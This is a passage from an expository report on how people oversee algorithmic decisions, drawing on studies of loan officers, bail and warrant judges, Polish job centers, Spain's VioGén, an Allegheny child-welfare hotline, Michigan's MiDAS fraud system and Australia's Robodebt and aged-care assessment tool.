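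The researchers mainly wanted to know whether lenders discriminated when they used their discretion. After the researchers accounted for the software's recommendation and the other risk factors they could observe, Black applicants were still 2 percentage points more likely to be refused than comparable White applicants, and Hispanic and Asian applicants about 1 point. The gap appeared both when lenders refused applicants the software had recommended and when they approved applicants it hadn't. The researchers think that risks missing from their data explain at least part of the gap. A study of lending in the early 1990s had found a gap of about 8 points for Black and Hispanic applicants. The later researchers credit the improvement to better compliance with fair-lending law, so not all of it should be attributed to the software.

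### Changing the inputs instead

A loan officer who disagrees with a credit score can change the inputs instead of overriding it. Suppose an applicant falls three points short of the cutoff, and the officer raises the income entry by including overtime. The software now recommends approval, the officer accepts, and the log shows that they agreed. Slides for *Rise of the Machines*, a study of car loans, cite 2013 work by Berg and colleagues on loan officers' incentives to get applications approved by manipulating hard information, meaning facts such as income that go into the score.

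Some changes are honest. An officer who adds a bonus that an applicant forgot to list corrects an error that would have made the score worse. But the correction can be unfair if she looks for forgotten bonuses only in some people's files. American Banker reported in its account of the 1997 bulletin that banks could face fair-lending citations if they helped one applicant improve his qualifications before scoring but didn't help others.

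Bhutta and colleagues looked for one version of this problem by comparing the incomes that mortgage borrowers gave in a survey with the incomes that lenders recorded. They found no sign that lenders were more likely to understate the incomes of minority borrowers. But the survey covered only people who got their loans, so it can't show what happened to applicants who were refused. It also doesn't show whether officers inflated incomes to get loans through. Where officers do change inputs, the override rate understates their influence, and an auditor who sees no overrides may wrongly conclude that the officers make no difference.

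### Does discretion improve the results?

In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) ran a randomized experiment that made it easier for lenders to depart from an AI model. The lenders were trade creditors, companies that sell goods to other businesses and let them pay later. All 428 used the Credit2B platform, whose neural network predicted which customers would pay on time and recommended a credit line for each. The average lender had more than 7,000 customers, so it could hardly have studied them all by hand. Most lenders used the platform's report to document loan approvals. Some lenders required staff to follow the recommendation strictly, while others allowed limited departures or required a senior manager's approval.

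On November 30, 2018, the researchers gave a random half of the lenders a slider that moved the recommended credit line up or down. An email, a webinar and a banner encouraged these lenders to use it if they had private information about a customer. Moving the slider changed the report, so they could depart from the model and still have the right paperwork. The other half saw no change, and neither group knew about the experiment.

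Departures from the model rose 18% more among lenders with the slider than among those without it. Lenders with the slider made many small cuts and a smaller number of large increases, without extending more credit overall, and shifted credit toward customers the model rated as riskier. Even so, over the next two months, the share of credit that customers failed to pay on time fell 13% more than in the comparison group, and their debts became less likely to end up with a collection agency.

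The benefit came mostly from private companies with no social media accounts, about which the model presumably had little information. Lenders with the slider did no better than lenders without it on public companies or on private ones with social media accounts, and they did worse on customers that several suppliers were competing for. The model was designed to predict late payment, but the lenders also wanted to sell goods. They may have taken the extra risk knowingly, since their total orders grew 68% more than those of the comparison group.

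Two months is a short time to judge credit decisions. Costello also sat on the platform's advisory board, and the platform didn't save the slider settings, so the researchers had to infer the slider's use from the amounts lent. Trade creditors deal with their customers constantly and may know more about them than a bank would. But randomization makes it hard to dismiss the finding that these employees already had useful knowledge before the slider arrived, and that their employers' procedures had kept them from using all of it. An outsider who looked only at how closely they followed the model might have concluded that they had nothing to add.

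Another randomized experiment had the opposite result. One of the ten largest American car lenders launched automated underwriting, and *Rise of the Machines* compared the algorithm with the lender's human underwriters. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2% higher profits and had 6.8% lower default rates. The human underwriters did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but considerably worse on riskier and more complex ones. The gap was also wider at thresholds where the underwriters' interests were more likely to conflict with the lender's.

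These results are compatible if what matters is whether the person has information that the model lacks. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied loan officers who used AI recommendations to make decisions at an online small-business lender. The officers added more to profits when decisions drew on more *soft information*, which is hard to record as data, and less when their own incentives interfered. A trade creditor who talks to a customer every week has plenty of soft information, while a car-loan underwriter may have little beyond the file that the algorithm has already processed.

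*Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026) discusses a field experiment by Tian Lu in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when urged to question AI recommendations instead of accepting them automatically. A bank that discourages overrides could therefore prevent useful corrections as well as bad ones.

### Overseeing a system that discriminates

A reviewer can also override recommendations often and still fail to stop the errors that matter. The European Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, tested whether human oversight protects people from discriminatory software. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with the help of an AI system. Some got recommendations from a system designed to be fair,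 and others from a generic system that discriminated. The full sample was 1,411 people who worked in personnel or banking, and the researchers also held interviews and workshops.

The professional overseers in this experiment were just as likely to follow the generic system, which discriminated, as the fair one, so their review did not prevent the discrimination. Gaudeul and colleagues report that replacing the generic system with the fair one reduced bias against women in the final decisions, but not bias by nationality.

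The Commission has described the participants' behavior in two ways. EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", while its later summary, EU Policy Lab (2025), emphasized that they followed both systems equally. Both can be true if participants rarely followed either system, and did so about equally often. But they can't have ignored the advice completely, because switching systems affected gender bias. They used their own judgment rather than rubber-stamping the advice, but they didn't distinguish the fair system from the unfair one.

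Discrimination is hard to spot partly because it is a pattern across cases, and a reviewer usually sees one case at a time. A refusal of a female applicant may be justified. Only a comparison with many similar male applicants would show that something was wrong, and a loan officer seldom has one. The study was an experiment, so it shows that professional experience was not enough to stop discriminatory recommendations, but not how often loan officers let them through at work.

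### Loans without a loan officer

Many lenders have formally removed people from the simpler decisions. The OCC's 2026 handbook repeats an older OCC booklet's description of retail lending, in which software sorts applications into four groups: automatic approval, automatic refusal, recommended approval and recommended refusal. Generally, only the recommended approvals and refusals go to a member of staff. Most decisions on unsecured loans are automatic, while loans secured by property usually still get some human review, for instance of the property's value. The agency gives car loans, credit cards and small-business loans as examples of lending where many banks automate approval.

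The handbook sets no loan size above which a person must decide. Banks set their own approval limits, as a dollar amount or a share of their capital, and larger or riskier loans generally need approval from a more senior person or a committee. The board of directors generally reviews any commercial loan whose default could damage the bank's finances. People therefore still review the largest loans, where a mistake is expensive and a review costs little compared with the loan.

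This division of labor affects the override rate. Suppose a bank gets 10,000 applications and its officers review all of them, overriding 200, or 2%. The bank then lets software decide the 8,000 easiest cases, where officers had made no overrides. The officers now override 200 of 2,000, or 10%, though their behavior hasn't changed. If the bank had instead automated the hard cases and left officers the easy ones, the rate would have fallen to zero.

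"Rubber-stamping" is a poor general description of what loan officers and underwriters do. Mortgage lenders depart from the software's recommendation in about one case in eleven, and trade creditors departed from theirs more often, with better results, once they had a convenient way to do so. Some officers may well approve whatever appears on the screen. In the EU, a score followed in this way can legally count as the decision itself, as the EU's highest court held in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. But letting the software decide is cheaper than paying people to sign without reading. The car lender's underwriters were still using their judgment, and affecting which loans were made, when the company launched its automated system. On the difficult loans, their judgment was worse than the algorithm's.

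## Judges with risk scores, and judges approving warrants online

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant waits at home or in jail until the case is over. In many courts, the judge first sees a *pretrial risk score*, which estimates how likely the defendant is to miss court or get into new trouble if released, and a recommendation based on it. Like a mortgage underwriter, she reviews a case that software has already assessed, and she can depart from its recommendation. She also can't find out how the people she jailed would have behaved if released, just as a lender can't find out whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

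### From a score to a recommendation

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a large mid-Atlantic city that began giving its judges risk scores in the mid-2000s. The software gives each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of being arrested again before the case ends. It adds up points for characteristics associated with these outcomes in past cases, such as age, earlier convictions, pending charges and being on parole, and converts the points into the scores.

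A fixed table turns the scores into a recommendation. The software recommends release without conditions for defendants with the lowest scores (about 25% of cases). For those in the middle, it recommends release with regular check-ins by phone (11%) or in person (48%). It recommends jail for everyone who scores 6 on the risk of a new arrest, whatever their other score (16%). The scores are predictions, but setting the cutoff for jail between 5 and 6 is a policy choice about how much risk to accept.

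The judge reads all this in a report that also contains facts the software doesn't use, such as the details of the charges, the defendant's address, whether he has a phone number, and sometimes a pretrial officer's warning about mental illness or a threat to a victim. She may override the recommendation, but the law lets her consider only the risk that the defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again. She may not jail someone before trial as a punishment.

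### How often judges disagree with the software

Angelova and colleagues analyzed 37,855 cases that came before 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. Of the defendants whom the software recommended releasing, 12% stayed in jail. Of those whom it recommended jailing, 54% went free. Applied to 1,000 typical cases, these rounded rates give:

| Per 1,000 cases | Released | Jailed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
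| Software recommends release | 739 | 101 | 840 |
| Software recommends jail | 86 | 74 | 160 |
| Total | 825 | 175 | 1,000 |

The overall override rate was 18%, about twice the rate at which mortgage lenders departed from their software. Not every override reflected a judge's own disagreement with the software. The researchers counted a defendant who couldn't pay his bail as jailed, even if the judge had expected him to pay. In about 8% of cases, the pretrial officer had also recommended departing from the software, nearly always toward jail, so some judges who overrode the software may have been agreeing with the officer. But neither explains why judges released more than half of the people the software recommended jailing. Judges who reject recommendations this often are clearly not rubber-stamping them, though we can't tell from the override rate whether they were right to disagree.

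### Measuring results that nobody saw

Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 13 of the 80 (16%) miss court or face a new arrest. To learn whether the software would have done better, one would have to release the 80 people with the lowest scores instead. Some of them are people the judge jailed, so nobody knows how they would have behaved. Angelova and colleagues estimated this from the differences between judges:

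1. Judges work in shifts, so people arrested at the same time and place get one judge or another more or less by chance. After adjusting for the shift, the researchers could treat the judges' caseloads as equally risky.
2. The researchers took all the defendants with scores up to a certain cutoff. For each judge, they calculated what share of this group she released and how many of those released went on to misconduct.
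3. Some judges released nearly everyone in the group, so very little was hidden in their cases. The researchers drew a line through the results of all 62 judges and extended it to a release rate of 100%. The end of the line gave an estimate for the whole group, including the people in jail.
4. They repeated this for a range of cutoffs, which showed how the algorithm would have done at different release rates.

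They could then compare each judge with the algorithm:

Difference = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate

Using the same release rate keeps a lenient judge from looking like a bad predictor just because she accepts more risk. The software recommended releasing a little over 80% of defendants, and the line gave a misconduct rate of 13.8% for that group. The imaginary judge's rate of 16% would therefore be about two points worse than the algorithm's.

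That is close to the real average. At the same release rates, the judges' choices led to a misconduct rate 2.4 percentage points higher than the algorithm's. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and an estimated 69% did worse than they would have by releasing people at random. The 69% estimate is rough, with a margin of error from about 40% to nearly all of the judges.

The judges may even have jailed the safer defendants. Of the people they released, 15.9% committed misconduct, but an estimated 14.7% of all defendants would have done so if everyone had been released. If both figures are right, only about 9% of the people in jail would have committed misconduct if released. But the estimate could easily be two points too low, in which case the people in jail would have been riskier than those released.

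The method depends on extending the line correctly, and on judges pursuing the one goal that the law gives them. The researchers got similar results when they drew the line in other ways, counted only violent new arrests, or weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. The method might count a judge as a poor predictor for releasing a defendant so that he could keep his job, when she was pursuing another goal. But when the researchers divided defendants by race, age, education or the seriousness of the charge, most judges still did worse than the algorithm within every group.

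In this city, human judgment had a large effect on outcomes, mostly for the worse. The software had not in practice replaced the judges, even though it had been in use for a decade and predicted misconduct better than most of them did. Aghion and Tirole's model implies that judges would defer more to such a system, but it assumes that people know how good the recommendations are. These judges had little chance to find out, because they never learned how the people they jailed would have behaved, and when someone they had released was arrested again, the case usually went to a different judge.

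### What the better judges did differently

About 10% of the judges did better than the algorithm. The researchers couldn't reliably identify them because many judges had too few cases, so they compared the judges who were very likely to be worse than the algorithm with all the rest.

The stronger and weaker judges rejected recommendations at similar rates, for defendants with similar scores, and gave similar weight to the facts that the software also used. The researchers built a model of each group's habits from those facts alone, and the two models performed almost identically. But the stronger judges did better than the model of their own habits, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs. The difference apparently came from how the judges used information that the software didn't have.

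The weaker judges were more reluctant than the stronger judges to release people who had no phone number or an out-of-state address, though neither was a strong predictor of risk. They were more willing to release people with a pretrial officer's warning on file, even though these warnings did predict misconduct. They also set money bail about 10 percentage points more often, without having been told what the defendant could afford. The stronger judges more often ordered supervision, drug or alcohol conditions, or no contact with a victim.

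The weaker judges also overreacted to individual cases. After handling a case in which a defendant on pretrial release faced a new charge of homicide or another serious violent crime, they lowered their release rate for unrelated defendants by 5.6 percentage points over their next four shifts. The stronger judges' release rate hardly changed.

In a survey, the weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, and the stronger ones to mental health, drug use and money. Experience, political party and a law degree didn't predict which group a judge belonged to, but former police officers were less likely to be among the stronger judges.

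The trade creditors and small-business loan officers did best when they knew something the model didn't. The bail judges complicate that finding, because they all got the same kind of report, with the same kinds of extra facts, and most of them made worse decisions with it.

### Influence and abdication

Even judges who often reject recommendations can be swayed by them. In the mid-Atlantic city, the release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changed from release to jail. Defendants just above and below that score were very similar, so the recommendation itself probably caused most of the drop.

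The size of the drop also helps show whether the software influenced the judges or decided for them. If the judges had always followed the software, they would have released everyone on one side of the line and nobody on the other, a drop of 100 percentage points. A drop of 14 points means the recommendation changed the result for roughly one defendant in seven near the line, assuming it didn't lead any judge to do the opposite of what the software recommended.

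Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a change in Kentucky to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the score behind it. According to Plausibly Exogenous' *Algorithmic Help* (2023), a newsletter summary of an earlier version of the paper, Kentucky's judges already saw risk scores, and in June 2011 they also began to get recommendations, but only in cases with scores below a cutoff. Albright could therefore compare cases with and without a recommendation, before and after the change.

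Recommendations to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in marginal cases. If judges would have been lenient in 50 of 100 such cases without the recommendation, they would be lenient in 65 to 70 with it. Judges already received the scores, so the recommendation gave them no new facts about the defendant. Albright's explanation is that it reduced the judge's liability for mistakes. In an earlier draft, Albright (2024) wrote of "reputational cover" for visible mistakes such as a violent rearrest.

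Albright's explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The recommendation could also have shown judges what threshold officials wanted them to use. If Albright is right, the recommendation protected judges from blame, which is the opposite of the problem Gaube and colleagues warned about, where reviewers take the blame for the software.

An article from the Minneapolis Fed on Albright's work places such systems on a scale from giving judges no algorithmic information to dictating the outcome with an algorithm-based rule. In between, judges get predictions alone or predictions with recommendations, and Kentucky moved from the first to the second. An increase of 30 to 40% in marginal cases shows that the recommendations had a strong influence, but not that judges abdicated by treating them as binding rules.

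Elections can also affect how much judges defer to risk scores. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that just before competitive partisan elections, bail judges up for reelection became much more likely to follow recommendations to jail high-risk defendants. They returned to normal soon after the vote, and misconduct rates barely changed. The judges' opinion of the software is unlikely to have changed with the election calendar, so fear of public blame is the more likely reason.

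### Search warrants in Utah

Judges who approve search warrants also review a proposal, but it comes from a police officer instead of an algorithm. The Fourth Amendment to the U.S. Constitution requires *probable cause* for a warrant, which roughly means a reasonable basis to believe that a search will turn up evidence of a crime. The judge is supposed to be a neutral check on the police. The person whose home or phone the police want to search almost never knows about the application, so nobody argues against it.

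In Utah, officers apply for warrants online. An officer picks a template, fills in the facts and submits a sworn statement called an affidavit. The system alerts the judge on call, who opens the document and either approves it or denies it with a reason. If she approves it, the system produces a mostly filled-in warrant. The system records to the second when she opened the affidavit and when she decided.

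de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley (2025), in *Unwarranted Warrants?*, used these records to study 33,465 applications, which more than 3,200 officers sent to 119 judges between March 2017 and January 2020. Leaving out applications that officers withdrew, judges approved 93% on the first submission and 98% eventually. The times were short:

| Decision | Median time | Fastest tenth took less than |
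|---|---|---|
| Approval | 2 min 50 s | 57 s |
| Denial | 6 min 54 s | 2 min 33 s |
| All, including withdrawn | 3 min 3 s | 57 s |

These figures are upper limits, because the clock kept running if the judge looked away. The median affidavit in an approved case had 979 words, which would take an average adult about four minutes to read. Judges probably read legal documents faster, and they can skip the standard wording and the officer's account of his qualifications. The facts alone had a median length of 465 words, which would take about two minutes. Even allowing for this, de Figueiredo and colleagues conclude that judges skimmed or didn't finish at least half of the affidavits they approved.

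Judges spent hardly any more time on long affidavits than on short ones. The correlation between length and review time was 0.07, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It was no higher when the researchers counted only the words that stated facts. After adjusting for the type of case, the judge and other factors, they did find a relationship, with about one extra minute of review for every 600 words. Simple cases don't explain the speed, since leaving out drunk-driving warrants, which are short and nearly identical, raised the median approval time by only 21 seconds.

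The researchers also read 231 randomly chosen approvals, and then 40 more that had taken a minute or less. Most had adequate grounds, but several did not. One judge let police take DNA from two people because officers had found a stolen gun under a car seat, though nothing in the affidavit connected the gun to a need for DNA. Another took 46 seconds to approve a nighttime no-knock search based on nearly 2,700 words of text, which would have required reading about 3,500 words a minute. A third took 39 seconds to sign a warrant for "a rose gold iPhone" that named neither an owner nor a place, so as written it covered any such phone.

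This kind of audit can find errors among approvals, but the researchers don't say what share of the 231 were bad. They couldn't read the denied applications because the state hadn't kept them, so the catch rate is unknown. According to KSL NewsRadio, the Utah Judiciary said the article contained some inaccuracies and had problems with its methods.

De Figueiredo and colleagues reject the idea that judges were rubber-stamping applications. Judges turned down more than 6% of first submissions, and some approved nearly everything while others in the same district approved less than 80%. Officers told the researchers that they sometimes held an application until a friendlier judge came on duty, which they would have no reason to do if every judge approved everything. Denials also took more than twice as long as approvals. Writing the reason must account for some of the extra time, but the pattern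 fits judges who expect to approve and slow down when something looks wrong, which would lead them to miss subtle faults while catching obvious ones.

### Why the bail judges disagreed more

The bail judges rejected 18% of recommendations and the warrant judges 6 to 7% of first applications. The gap may come partly from which cases reach the judges rather than how carefully they review them. The software scores every defendant, whereas an officer applies for a warrant only when he expects to get it. If he knows that the judge will refuse a weak affidavit, he may write a better one or not apply, so the judge's review can prevent bad searches without leaving a denial in the records. About 70% of the applications that failed or were withdrawn the first time eventually passed, some perhaps because the officer had supplied what was missing.

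Time doesn't explain much of the difference, since bail hearings in the mid-Atlantic city generally lasted less than five minutes and the judge had usually made up her mind from the report beforehand. In Utah, the busiest district handled about 15 applications a day and one rural district fewer than one, but the median approval took around 2 minutes 50 seconds in both, so the number of applications doesn't explain the speed. Some judges may still have been short of time, because judges on call have other urgent work. Warrant review was also quick before it moved online, so the online system isn't the cause. De Figueiredo and colleagues cite a 1980s study in which observers sat in on 84 warrant proceedings and recorded a median of 2 minutes 12 seconds.

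The lack of an opposing party may explain only part of the difference. Nobody tells the warrant judge what the officer has left out, but the bail judges heard little argument either. The prosecutor was almost never at the hearing, and the public defender offered only perfunctory information. The bail judges did have a report from an agency with no stake in the outcome, including facts that could count against the recommendation. The warrant judge has only a statement by the person who wants her approval, so her position is closer to that of the UnitedHealth doctor whose file contained no case for the patient.

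Bail judges are more exposed to public blame than judges who approve warrants. If a released defendant commits a violent crime, the public can blame the judge who released him. A bad search rarely gets that much attention. The judge who approved it is immune from lawsuits over it and usually doesn't learn whether the police found anything. In a study of 7,500 criminal cases in nine counties, defendants got physical evidence thrown out in only 0.69%. Fear of blame can explain why bail judges sometimes jailed people whom the software recommended releasing, but that fear should also have stopped them from releasing more than half of the people the software recommended jailing.

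Those releases suggest that the judges had their own views about who belonged in jail. Their release rates ranged from just over 70% to more than 95%, even though they were assigned similar defendants by chance. A bail judge chooses between two outcomes that both matter a great deal to the defendant, while a warrant judge decides only whether an officer she may deal with again next week has met the low standard of probable cause. In two surveys, judges said they had to be, on average, 45% and 50% certain to find probable cause.

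## Benefit offices and police: scores that staff rarely changed, and systems that left staff out

A bail judge who disagrees with a risk score can order something else. Staff in benefit offices and police stations often have less discretion. They apply rules that other people wrote, and those rules may limit or forbid departures from the software's output.

### Job centers in Poland

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centers used software to sort every unemployed person into one of three profiles. A clerk interviewed each person at the computer, and many of the answers came from fixed lists. According to HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, the question about a person's main obstacle to finding work had 22 possible answers. The software turned the answers into a score and the score into a profile, which determined what help the person could apply for. Profile I covered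 2% of the unemployed, profile II 65% and profile III 33%.

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, found that profiling shut many people out of job-market programs and left them no right of appeal. People often didn't know how the profiling worked or what its consequences would be. Fundacja Panoptykon, a Polish digital-rights group, gathered statistics from 100 labor offices, interviewed officials and unemployed people, and called for a right to appeal the result.

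HIIG also reports that the rules made it difficult to change a person's category, so a clerk who left nearly every profile alone may have been following the rules, whatever she thought of the software. She probably influenced the result earlier, in the interview. If an applicant had two obstacles to finding work, such as a bad back and a small child, the clerk had to pick the main one. Like the loan officer who adds overtime to an applicant's income, she could affect the result this way without overriding it. The lack of appeals also meant that the scheme produced no reversals to learn from.

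### Risk levels for victims of domestic violence in Spain

Spanish police have more freedom than the Polish clerks had, but they seem to use it rarely. When a woman reports violence by a partner, they use software called VioGén to estimate her risk of further violence. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* explains that an officer then chooses from the protection measures for her risk level, which range from occasional discreet checks at the lowest levels to an alarm button at the highest. An officer who thinks the level is too low can raise it by hand.

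AlgorithmWatch cites a 2014 study in which officers kept the computed risk level in 95% of cases. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk* gives the same figure, as does a New York Times investigation reported in The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). The figures may match because officers' habits stayed the same for a decade, or because the later accounts rely on the 2014 study.

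Eticas, which audits algorithms, concluded that the police were in effect leaving the decision to the software. The 95% figure doesn't establish that, because nobody has published an error rate to compare it with. Officers may have raised the level for most of the women whom the software rated too low, or for only a few of them. To find out, someone would have to reassess a sample of the cases officers left unchanged and check what later happened to those women.

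The Spanish government has made that difficult. Eticas says it offered the ministry a free, confidential audit several times from 2018, without result. In 2021 it began an outside audit with the Ana Bella Foundation instead, using reverse engineering. Of the women interviewed, 80% reported problems with VioGén, and only 35% knew their risk level. According to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), the government has also refused to open the algorithm to outside audit and has not released comprehensive data on how well it works.

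Juan José López Ossorio, a psychologist who has been in charge of VioGén since its early stages, told AlgorithmWatch that it is a simple algorithm that gives more weight to the items research has linked most closely to repeat violence. He declined to disclose the formula. If the weights are good, officers may be right to accept most of the risk levels VioGén assigns, but nobody outside the government can check this without the data.

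Spain overhauled the system in January 2025. Victoria Rosell, a judge who had been the government's delegate on gender violence, said it could be more accurate if it also drew on health and education records. Natalia Morlas, who heads a victims' rights group, welcomed the changes but wanted close human oversight to continue. Better data might not help with that, because a more accurate score leaves officers fewer errors to catch and perhaps less reason to look for them. The 95% figure covers the system before the overhaul, not how officers have used the new version.

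### A hotline whose workers noticed wrong scores

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* studies a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect the county should investigate. These workers also had risk scores to help them, from software the county introduced in August 2016, but a fault in the software made some of the scores wrong.

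The software used two models. One estimated how likely the authorities were to later remove a child from the home, and the other estimated how likely someone was to call about the child again. The software converted both estimates to a scale from 1 to 20 and displayed the highest score for any child in the case. If a child's removal score was 18 or more, the screen marked the call for mandatory investigation. Despite the name, a worker could still close such a call with a supervisor's approval.

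The fault was in the live database queries, which sometimes returned a zero when the records held a different value. The software could score a family with a long history as if it had none. Most displayed scores were still right or nearly right, which may be why nobody noticed at first. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* covers 11,802 calls from before and after the software came into use. For the later calls, the researchers could recalculate the score that the worker should have seen.

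The clearest result concerns calls that displayed a middling score of 11 to 15:

| Displayed score of 11 to 15 | Workers sent it for investigation | Investigators then opened a case |
|---|---|---|
| Correct score was higher | Almost 60% | More than half |
| All other calls | About 30% | 15% |

The workers sent the underrated calls forward about twice as often as the calls in the other row, although they would have treated both rows alike if they had gone by the screen alone. The investigators' visits suggest that the workers were right to do this. Among calls that should have carried the mandatory mark, they sent forward roughly the same share whatever score they saw, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

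The workers were less good at spotting false alarms. They rejected 43% of the wrong mandatory marks and a little under 34% of the correct ones. This modest gap probably understates how well they judged, because a call that should have scored 17 may deserve an investigation as much as one that scores 18. Below the highest scores, though, the researchers found no clear sign that workers discounted scores that were too high. In both cases, the researchers compared scores with what the model would have calculated from the right data, not with the true risk to each child, which nobody knows.

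The workers did take the software into account. After it arrived, they sent forward 71% of the calls whose correct score was high enough for the mandatory mark, up from 58%, and investigators opened a new case after 21% of investigations, up from 18%. The overall share of calls sent forward stayed at about 45%, probably because the county investigates as many cases as it has staff for.

The researchers' main explanation is that workers could still open the county's own records, which contained hundreds of items on each family. The fault had corrupted the software's inputs but not these records. The workers had also heard the call, which the software had no access to. They had learned the job before the score was introduced, so they knew how to read the records without it. The researchers wondered whether people hired later would do as well.

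The Polish clerks interviewed the people they profiled, but the software's data came from the same interviews, and the clerks had to fit what they heard into fixed answers. The hotline workers could check the score against a separate source, and the county let them act on what they found. The study can't show which of these advantages mattered most, because all the hotline workers had all of them.

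It also leaves open whether the software should have shown the facts behind each score, since the screen showed only the score itself. If workers had seen "no previous reports" next to a family they knew well, they might have discovered the fault early. But they might also have relied on a tidy summary and not opened the records.

### Fraud findings without a person in Michigan

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency openly let a computer system decide cases, which VioGén's critics say happened quietly in Spain. The new system, MiDAS, flagged cases in which a worker's account differed from the employer's and then issued a finding of fraud "without any human intervention", as a critic put it in a report by Michigan Public (2015), the state's public radio network. The state also laid off many of the agency's staff, according to the Wisconsin Law Review.

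Government Technology reported that MiDAS ran without human backup until August 7, 2015, and processed cases from as far back as 2007. In 2014 the agency found fraud in more than 26,000 cases, over five times its yearly average. Michigan charged a penalty of four times the alleged overpayment, so someone accused of taking $1,000 too much owed $5,000 before interest. The fund that collected penalties and interest grew from $3 million to more than $69 million in about a year.

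The agency later reviewed many of the findings and reported separately on those that the computer had made alone and those in which staff had some part. The first figure comes from a Guardian article in the AI Incident Database, and the second from Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017):

| Who made the fraud finding | Findings reviewed | Share that were wrong |
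|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 22,427 | 93% |
| Computer, with some staff involvement | 14,454 | 47.5% |

At the time of the second report, the agency was about halfway through reviewing roughly 28,000 findings that had involved staff, so its final rate may have differed.

How much the staff reduced errors is unknown. The share of wrong findings was 47.5% in cases with staff involvement, against 93% in the others, but the cases that reached a person were probably stronger to begin with. If both groups had started with 93 wrong flags in every 100, and staff had thrown out only wrong ones, they would have had to catch about 93% of the errors to reach 47.5%. They would also have had to review around 210,000 flags to end up with 28,000 findings, which is hard to believe of an agency that was shedding staff. "Some level of staff involvement" might also cover anything from a proper inquiry to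 a single keystroke.

Staff took part in thousands of false accusations. The agency explained that it had averaged quarterly wage information in 72% of the findings with staff involvement that it reversed. For example, if a cook earns $6,500 in the first half of a 13-week quarter and then loses her job, averaging gives her $500 in every week, including those for which she truthfully reported no earnings. Her claim now looks fraudulent, and an employee who compares it with the averaged wages will confirm the finding, however carefully he reads. To catch the error, he would need her weekly pay records and a reason to ask for them.

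Counts of the victims vary with the period and cases included. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the system flagged a total of 53,633 cases of fraud. A document published by the Maryland General Assembly reports 40,195 findings made by algorithm alone, 85% of them wrong. The University of Michigan (2024) estimates that the state falsely accused about 40,000 people, and reports a $20 million settlement nearly nine years after the affair.

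The agency said that since August 2015 only trained staff had decided fraud cases, but in a report by Michigan Public (2016), John Philo of the Sugar Law Center said that the state was still deciding such cases automatically. A later state law forbids the agency to find fraud without human verification, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Human verification can be thorough or cursory, as the example of Cigna's medical directors shows, and staff had already been involved in thousands of the wrong findings.

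### From Robodebt to aged care in Australia

Australia's Robodebt scheme automated the recovery of supposed welfare overpayments "with devastating results", according to Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care*. It used much the same shortcut as Michigan, spreading a person's annual income evenly over the year. The government then left the person to disprove any resulting debt, whereas officers had previously investigated income mismatches themselves. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, later examined the scheme and recommended, among other things, that people affected by automated decisions have a way to seek review and a plain-language explanation, that the government publish the rules and algorithms behind such decisions, and that an independent body audit them.

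On November 1, 2025, Australia began using another algorithm to decide how much home care the government will fund for an older person. This time staff are involved at every stage, but they are not allowed to change the result. An assessor visits or phones the person and records her health, mobility and circumstances in the Integrated Assessment Tool, which can take up to three hours for someone with complex needs. The algorithm then assigns one of eight levels of ongoing support, based on what she can do for herself, how much of the help she needs she already gets, and any complications that set her apart from others in a similar position. A second official, the assessment delegate, issues the decision.

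Assessors could override the tool during its trials, and guidance from May 2025 still allowed them to adjust the result, according to HelloCare (2025). The government removed that option just before the launch. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), released under Australia's freedom of information law, includes the talking points that officials prepared for calls to the assessment organizations. According to the talking points, if the tool recommends level 5, the assessor must accept it. Officials explained that the legal criteria for each level did not allow assessors to choose a different one.

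The override button stayed on the screen because assessors still needed it to recommend residential care or certain short-term programs, but they were not allowed to use it to change a home-support level. The department planned to monitor overrides and raise improper ones with the assessors' employers as part of managing their contracts, though it promised to be "supportive and educational" at first. American bank examiners also count overrides, but a bank can tolerate a few and compare how those loans turn out.

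The officials drafted an answer in case anyone asked how the department would know that the algorithm was right without assessors' clinical judgment. They would say that the algorithm drew on more than 22,000 assessments and that the department would monitor and update it. Those assessments came from a 2023 trial, and the consultants who reviewed the trial data for the department had written that judging whether the system could replace a human decision-maker was "out of scope" for them. They thought it prudent to run such a system for a while without letting it determine anyone's funding. According to Liao, in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, senators later learned that the algorithm itself had never been trialled before the launch.

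### What the delegate is for

At a Senate hearing, David Pocock, an independent senator, asked what purpose the delegates served. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* quotes his complaint that "they can't change it, but they're the decision maker". Julia Atkinson, a department official, replied that the delegate makes sure the assessor has filled in the tool properly. In her account, the assessor's decisions are to run the algorithm and to confirm that the answers describe the person accurately.

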